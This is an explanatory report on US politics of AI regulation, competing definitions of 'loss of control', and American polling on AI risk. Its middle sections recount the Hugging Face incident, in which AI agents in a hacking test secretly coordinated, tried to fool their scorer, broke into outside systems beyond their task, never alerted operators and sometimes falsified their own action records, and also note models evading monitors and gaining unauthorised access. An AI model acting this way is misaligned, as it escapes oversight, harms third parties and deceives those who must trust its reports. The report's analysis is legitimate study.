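# Public and political pressure for AI regulation and the fear of losing control of advanced AI

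## How control of AI became a political question

AI regulation is the body of laws, orders and agreements that governments use to set conditions on how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Between 2023 and 2026 it grew from a specialist subject into a national political issue in the United States. Many of those who wanted rules cited the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system might act against the intentions of the people running it and those people might be unable to stop or correct it in time. This differs from misuse, in which the system works as its user wants and the user does the harm.

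People feared losing control of AI before the technology existed. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were writing about thinking machines and society in 1950 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). For decades, mostly scientists, philosophers and novelists discussed the question. Then in November 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on almost any subject, and people could try such a system for themselves. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

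Politicians took longer to see AI as something that might need controlling. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 most of them saw it as a more ordinary product, perhaps comparable to a consumer app or cryptocurrency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he dates the change to the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview proved good enough at finding software flaws to worry banks and security agencies.

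### Frontier AI, agents, superintelligence and self-improvement

In AI, a model is the trained program that produces the answers, and ChatGPT is a product built around one. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 was a frontier model, and it could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Opus 3 was no longer a frontier model, though its abilities had not declined. Because the frontier changes this quickly, it is difficult to draft a law that applies only to frontier models. Amodei proposes covering every model whose developer used more than a set amount of computing power.

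An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and computers, without a person directing each step. Anthropic describes a case in which tens of thousands of its training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than some text and access to the computer cluster. Without being told which steps to take, Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that goes wrong may already have changed something on somebody's computer.

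*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, exclude systems that excel at only one task, such as DeepMind's own AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They also distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system roughly as capable as a median person across most mental tasks.

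Their definition of superintelligence sets a high bar and is more exact than most in the political debate. A superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so on virtually any task, in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they cannot build a superintelligence first and give it the problem.

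A change in US government terminology has made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) reported that President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the term as a replacement for "Artificial Intelligence". A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot. In the chapters that follow, "superintelligence", written as one word, keeps its older, narrower meaning.

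*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Genewein and colleagues explain that growth accelerates if AI speeds up AI research, because the research yields better and more numerous AI systems that speed it up further. An "intelligence explosion" is the fast version of this. Friction normally slows such growth in nature and in economies long before it runs away, but they consider it unknown at what point friction would slow AI research.

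Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without people, did not yet exist. Claude was already doing parts of that work. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In a study published that April, Claude agents designed all their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. By September the term was widely used enough for the Associated Press to write an explainer on it, which Fortune published as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

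### Who presses for rules, and who against

Most voters take part in the politics of AI only at elections and when a pollster calls, and their concerns go beyond losing control of it. Amodei, for example, thinks the hostility to data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is mostly an outlet for wider economic anxiety.

Campaign groups try to turn public opinion on AI into rules, or to prevent this. Two American non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised the best-known open letters on the dangers of advanced AI. Other groups lobby in Washington, such as the AI Policy Network, which wants the country to prepare for AI that matches human thinking. Both sides also spend on elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, which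 gets money from AI investors and executives, supports candidates who favour light regulation, while Public First supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, predicts that spending on AI in the 2028 election will far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

The most prominent researchers calling for government action are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. In September 2026 they joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning about automated AI research, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Some of the sharpest warnings come from people who have left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, gives one in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Other researchers,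 such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, expect much less dramatic change. They describe AI as a "normal technology" that may matter as much as the internet did and to which societies can adapt. Both men nevertheless contributed to the international report that Bengio chairs, which draws on more than 100 experts and recommends no particular policy.

AI companies disagree about how to control AI. Amodei wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, modelled on aviation safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A company can also support regulation in general but oppose a particular clause. Alex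 Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, accused OpenAI and others of lobbying to weaken it, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

In the United States, the states moved first on AI regulation. California passed SB 53, New York the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, all of which mainly require companies to disclose what they do. In Congress, a committee normally has to approve a bill before the full House or Senate votes on it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

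Support for controlling AI does not divide neatly by party. In the same month, Republican senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on either proposal. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill. But *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported little agreement in Congress on what to do.

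A president can act sooner than Congress through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and need no congressional vote. Trump has issued more than one on AI, though Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, noted that the administration says it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In October 2026 Trump also announced a new AI body, which CBS News covered in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Elsewhere, the European Union has a general law on AI, China has its own rules, and governments have met at AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India since 2023.

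### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: In an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, researchers and technology executives called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.
- 30 May 2023: Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
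- November 2023: At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, governments issued a declaration that listed misuse and problems of control among the risks at the frontier, as Bengio and colleagues recall.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.
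- 2 June 2026: Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Mid-September 2026: Amodei published a plan for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman spoke up for pacing.
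- 28 September 2026: Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order on the same day that leading technology companies signed a separate accord.
- 4 December 2026: Congress had before it three proposals, by the count of Hashim and colleagues, that would let the government block dangerous frontier models.

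### Fears, demands and government action

Newspapers often don't distinguish between what people fear, what they ask for and what governments do. A fear is a belief about what might happen and how much it troubles the person, and researchers mostly measure it with surveys. A person may fear losing a job to AI, criminals using it, a system that nobody can switch off, all of these or none.

The mildest demands in this debate are for information, such as a duty to report accidents. Stronger demands, in increasing order, are compulsory tests, a licence before release, pacing, a pause (stopping development for a period or until a condition is met) and an outright ban. People who are equally alarmed can want different things. In September 2026 Sanders wanted superintelligence outlawed, while Altman wanted progress that was still rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". People can also want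 the same slowdown for different reasons, such as concern about wages or about extinction.

Governments' actions are on record in the laws they pass, the orders they sign, the agreements they reach with companies and the bills they let lapse. Governments may hold back even when they share the public's fears. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench useless rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

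In Booth's account of the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Bores wanted the law to require companies to disclose such events. California and New York already had disclosure laws. These required a report only if an incident put over 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or threatened to destroy property worth over $1 billion, so OpenAI had no legal duty to report the break-in.

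## What "loss of control" means

Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition. Pilots use the phrase when an aircraft strays from its flight path, and car engineers use it when a vehicle leaves its driver's intended path. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared research papers and policy documents and found that the term has no settled meaning in AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a policy specialist who calls the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions.

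### Three official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the strictest definition. Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". The 2025 edition spoke of "no clear path to regaining control". By adding "extremely costly", the newer wording includes disasters that people do manage to end. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

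The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a 2025 guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, uses a looser definition, covering the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A broad definition makes sense because model providers are supposed to look for this danger before anything happens. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess it, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

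California's SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" but never defines it. It counts the loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | Bengio and colleagues | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the system itself aim to escape? | No; a person may have told it to | No; misaligned aims are one possible cause among several | No, though a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer |
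| How severe must it be? | Severe, with no set figure | No figure, but the code deals only with risks that could significantly affect the EU market | Death or bodily injury |
| How long must it last? | No set time | No set time | No set time |
| Can people regain control? | Only at extreme cost, or never | Possibly | Makes no difference |

Oddly, the Californian loss-of-control clause would cover a model that was out of its operators' control for a minute and injured one person, but not one that was out of control for a year and hurt nobody.

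None of the three requires a machine to want things the way a human does. For instance, Bengio and colleagues define deception by a system's outputs and their effects, and leave open whether the system experiences anything.

A 2025 bill from senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly, including cases where a system behaves contrary to its programming or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this covers many software bugs. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition, people may raise false alarms over lesser events. They rate events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.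 The boundaries between these categories are deliberately rough.

### Misuse, malfunction, security failure and dependence

For everyday purposes a middle sense is enough: operators cannot promptly stop or correct a system that acts against their intentions. This excludes misuse and ordinary malfunctions, which nobody wanted but operators can stop. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Its maker could still switch it off. However, Stix and colleagues count malfunctions among the possible triggers of a loss of control, even when the system has no misaligned goal.

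A security failure is a fault in a barrier, such as an unlocked door. The term applies whether a thief, an AI agent or nobody goes through, so a single event can be both a security failure and a loss of control.

Even if no AI escapes, people may come to depend on AI by handing over decisions bit by bit until they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from scientists in several countries, includes it in the definition of loss of control.

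### The argument, premise by premise

The case for fearing loss of control rests on four premises: AI systems will become very capable, some will pursue aims that nobody intended, their operators may not notice or be able to stop them, and the harm could be very large.

Some experts think AI will never acquire all the skills it would need to escape human control. A system would have to hide, plan over long periods and survive attempts to shut it down, in combination and outside a laboratory. Evidence from as recently as February 2026 supported these doubts. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents lost track of long tasks, and that models could not reliably copy themselves to new machines, partly because cloud companies check their customers' identities. Part of this objection is now out of date. By July, agents at OpenAI were cooperating for days and exploiting previously unknown software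 flaws. The argument that humans could lose control also doesn't require superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, as Stix and colleagues note, needs only a "sufficiently capable machine". The objection still holds in one respect, because nobody has yet seen a system with the full combination of skills.

A more basic objection to the premise about unintended aims is that software has no aims. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In an interview the institute published, Khlaaf called the idea that OpenAI's models have autonomy or intent "a convenient framing" for the company. One reply is that an "aim" here is only what a system's behaviour tends towards, and that training can produce tendencies its designers never chose. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin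 that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

A coin-chasing agent is harmless, so experiments like these show that unintended aims arise, but not whether dangerous ones will. After the Hugging Face attack, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such behaviour.

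Some experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time to switch the system off. Laboratory evidence up to early 2026 mostly supported this view. When models tried to undermine oversight, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. But researchers can only count the attempts they know about. Models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, and training that penalises evasion can instead teach a model to evade the monitor. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that there is no clear consensus on which warning signs to look for.

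The size of the harm depends heavily on what people connect AI systems to. A system with no route to a power grid, for example, cannot shut it down. Stix and colleagues doubt that people will keep limiting these connections, because companies and governments have growing economic and strategic reasons to use AI in high-stakes work. The July agents did little damage, but Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a group that behaved no worse but was more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and it assumes that defences will improve more slowly than the agents.

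The argument needs all four premises to be true, so people who have read the same experiments can reach very different estimates of the danger. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the danger at about 24%, while someone who gives each 20% should put it at about 0.16%. Some experts think that even a modest probability deserves attention when the worst outcome is human extinction.

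### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had attacked it over a weekend. The company did not know whose agents they were and had gone to the police. It called the attack "different from anything we had handled before" (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, its most advanced public model at the time, and on a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack.

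OpenAI disclosed more over the next five weeks. On 28 July it said the agents had also got into four accounts on other online services. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work in isolation had begun leaving one another messages during training in May. An OpenAI team saw some of this later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was.

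Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to a test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to break into software. Some of the tasks were impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found each other in the process. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

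OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had a general method for producing answers that would pass. They kept going because they had read a paper on the test and acted as though the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

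The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were out of bounds. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, in small and easily noticed trials. Yet Greenblatt (2026) reported in a short summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to deceive the scorer.

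These findings call for some caution. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their text. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intrusion reached.

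The harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, took full control of one of its servers and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the agents and stopped them on its own systems. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up the message board they used for the attack. By the end of that day, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

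### Was it a loss of control?

The incident was a loss of control in the everyday sense, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions and OpenAI did not stop them for eleven days. OpenAI could arguably have stopped them at any time, and it did so once it looked, but an off switch is not much use to an operator who does not know that anything is wrong. The incident also seems to fit the EU code's wording, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models.

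The incident falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues describe it. OpenAI regained control by ending the test runs and locking away the internal model, and although it also delayed other training, the disruption was far from extreme. Nobody was hurt, so California's loss-of-control clause does not apply. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident was probably a deviation.

People who accept these facts still disagree about how to interpret them. Booth reported in July that observers were calling the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

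Khlaaf thinks the real subject is OpenAI's engineering, and that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. The models had permission to connect to a service for downloading software, so in Khlaaf's view the test environment was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where engineers often physically cut the internet connection. AI companies mostly rely on sandboxes, which are software enclosures, and Khlaaf told Booth that these are "notoriously insecure".

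Other specialists also faulted the set-up. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert, said in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* that OpenAI had given a hacking agent "indirect access to the internet". Jason Keirstead, an executive at LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need the connection. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed how serious the incident was.

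OpenAI says in its defence that the agents had no direct internet access and got out through a flaw that was unknown at the time. One of its employees told Booth that nobody can patch everything "a creative AI can do". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also doubt that better security controls alone would prevent a repetition. Anthropic disclosed in April that a model in internal use had gained unauthorised access, which it realised after a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. These incidents might mean that capable models are hard to contain, or that AI companies share bad habits.

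Khlaaf is very likely right that a physically isolated test would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. But the lack of isolation explains only how they got out. OpenAI had told the models to hack, as KQED put it, but had not told them to break into another company's servers. Hundreds did so anyway, some after noting that it was outside their task. Isolation will also be of limited use in the future, because companies sell agents to work on the open internet.

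Khlaaf's view of who was to blame is more convincing than the headlines about rogue machines. OpenAI ran a test with impossible tasks and weakened safeguards, and missed the significance of earlier signs. It also found that cheating had become more frequent during one of the internal model's training runs, which had rewarded it. The agents' unintended aims therefore had causes that OpenAI could have looked for. The incident was both a security failure and a brief loss of control.

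### Two contrasting cases

A criminal might use an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers and steal patient records. The harm could be much worse than in July, but nobody would have lost control of the agent, because it would do what the criminal asked and stop when told. This is misuse, and rules against it would cover who can use such a model and which requests it refuses.

Suppose the criminal instructs the agent to copy itself and resist removal, and then cannot call it back. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers this case because it includes systems that undermine human control on somebody's instructions. The attack began as misuse and became a loss of control once nobody, including the criminal, could stop it without enormous cost.

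A firm that can no longer work without its AI is the reverse case. For example, an AI might handle all of an insurer's claims, years after the experienced staff left. The system does what the managers want, and they can switch it off at any time, but the business would stop. Regaining control has arguably become extremely costly, which meets half of Bengio and colleagues' definition, but the system is not operating outside anyone's control, so the other half is not met. An economy full of such firms would look more like the passively ceded control described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes losing control too gradually to notice as the most dangerous scenario.

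Dependence can also turn an ordinary fault into a loss of control. If the insurer's system began to reject valid claims, the managers might notice within the hour and know how to switch it off, but leave it running because the company depends on it.

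## How worried Americans are, and what polls can show

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll released by Quinnipiac University in Connecticut on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. That month the polling company Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Only about 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under advances in computers and technology, according to its *Most Important Problem*.

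Both results can be accurate, because Quinnipiac asked people specifically about human survival, while Gallup let them name a subject themselves.

### Concern, likelihood, salience and rank

People can be concerned about a risk they think is unlikely, as homeowners can be about fire. Questions about concern also don't specify what to rate, so some people answer according to how bad the outcome would be, while others also consider how likely they think it is. A person who gives human extinction a 1% chance could reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

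Far fewer people think extinction from AI is likely. About a quarter did when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. The share depends heavily on the time frame. The research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

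Such percentages are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. In an early survey on nine possible causes of human extinction, YouGov, an online polling company, found that 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion.

*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not what they think about it when asked. Gallup's open question is a good test of salience because it doesn't prompt people to think of AI. Fewer than 0.5% of people gave a technology answer in May, June and July 2026, and 1% did in August and September. The category is an imperfect measure of worry about AI because it includes other technology, and someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment". Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would still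 be far below 73%. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 72% worried about AI little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

AI also ranks low when people have to rank issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. In The Argument's poll, 6% put AI among their top two issues, though people can also be concerned about issues outside their top two.

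AI may not remain a low priority for voters. The Argument's director of political data pointed out that polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans until the ruling was overturned. A colleague worried that AI would become a priority only through a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably a small crisis, but two months later AI was still at the bottom of the list that Gold reported.

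### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac's wording makes it fairly easy to express concern, because "could potentially threaten" covers almost anything that isn't impossible. YouGov has asked about a stronger claim, that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned about this (YouGov, 2023). In a separate YouGov survey that asked about "a technology" without naming AI, 41% were concerned. Wording probably explains much of the gap between these figures and Quinnipiac's 73%, but not all of it, because the dates and samples also differ.

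Two polls on slowing AI down differ just as much. In July 2023, a YouGov poll covered in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that 72% of voters preferred to slow the development of AI and 8% to speed it up. Six months later, the polling company Verasight gave people an argument for each side before they answered. The argument for faster development was that it would improve lives and make economies richer, and the argument for slower development was that it would address risks to safety. People could also choose neither side. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% favoured slowing down, 24% favoured speeding up and 29% chose neither. Opinion is unlikely to have changed by 25 points in six months without other polls showing it. More likely, many people lean towards caution without feeling strongly about it, and will choose a middle option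 if a pollster offers one.

Survey researchers also have to deal with acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents. In October 2025, majorities of the 2,519 adults surveyed by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) agreed with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. Many of them may really have had mixed feelings, but a survey with only the fearful statements would have made the public look alarmed. Pollsters can get round this by having people choose between opposites. The non-partisan Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It also varies the order of the first two answers, in case people favour whichever comes first.

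A forced choice hides how strongly people feel about the option they reject. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. People who worried about both had to pick one, so the 33% leaves out some Americans who fear AI agents. Less than two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, in a poll that let respondents express more than one worry.

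The forced choice does help to interpret Quinnipiac's own headline figure. If 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 52% worried more about human misuse, at least 25% of adults must be in both groups. The 73% can include people who expect terrorists to design a plague with AI as well as people who expect the AI to escape, so it is a poor measure of how many people fear loss of control.

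### Who answers

Polls also differ in how they find people. For a probability panel, the pollster randomly selects households from a nearly complete list of the country's addresses and invites them to join, so nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, uses such a panel, and so does Pew. An opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. This is much cheaper, but the people who sign up may differ from those who don't.

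Pollsters correct for some of these differences by weighting. If graduates make up 50% of the people who answer but only 40% of adults, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person. AP-NORC (2026) weighted its July 2026 poll by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) weighted its polling that month by similar characteristics, plus party identification. Quinnipiac pays for all its polls itself, so no outside client has a say in the questions.

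Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster has measured. People paid to answer online surveys probably spend more time on computers than others of the same age and education, which matters when the subject is AI. Researchers at Rutgers University tried to allow for this in a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults from an opt-in sample. They set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, then weighted the answers by internet use and other factors (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*).

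Careless answers are also a problem, particularly for rare opinions. If 10% of a sample picks at random between two answers, an opinion that nobody holds will still appear to have 5% support. This could badly distort a finding that 9% of people expect extinction within ten years, but it would make little difference to a finding that half the country is worried.

### Is AI developing too fast?

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The margin of sampling error was ±2.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about ±2.1 points, but weighting some people's answers more than others' makes a poll less precise.

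In the poll that Gold reported earlier the same month, the figure was about half. Several things could explain the gap of about 14 points, and simple arithmetic helps distinguish between them.

Chance is not a plausible explanation. A poll of 1,502 people has a margin of error of at least 2.5 points, so two polls of these sizes would rarely differ by more than about 4 points by chance.

AP-NORC sampled from all adults and the other pollster only from registered voters, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap between their results. If 70% of adults are registered to vote and half of them think AI is developing too fast, about 97% of unregistered adults would have to think so too for the figure among all adults to reach 64%. A Fox News poll in January 2026 had also found 59% of voters saying "too quickly", according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward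 From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Timing might explain some of the gap. Semafor published its story on 16 September, before most people could have heard about Amodei's plan for a slowdown or Altman's support for pacing, and AP-NORC began interviewing eight days later. But high figures were common long before then. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Timing could explain the whole gap only if worry had fallen sharply over the summer and then risen back within two weeks.

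The client is also unlikely to explain the result. The September poll was for a new organisation launched by Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, so any bias from the client would probably have raised the figure.

The most likely remaining cause is the questions themselves, including the answers they offered. Pew's February question shows how much those answers can matter. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. The share saying "too quickly" was 63% of all respondents but 75% of those who gave an opinion. In AP-NORC's poll, only about 3% fell outside the three main answers, so leaving them out hardly changes the share. The two polls' headline figures are one point apart partly by coincidence.

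Quinnipiac asked about speed differently, giving people four options for what American AI companies should do. In that poll, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is more than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Presumably few people want to slow down something they think is moving at the right pace, so the gap is probably another effect of how the questions were asked. It seems safe to say that at least half of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and that about two-thirds will say so if asked a simple, neutral question.

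### The trend since 2023

Since the wording matters so much, the best evidence of change comes from one pollster repeating the same question. Pew's question about concern and excitement has run the longest. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By the following summer, 52% were. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% again in June 2026. Pew also asked in 2021, with a longer introduction about what AI programs do, and found 37%.

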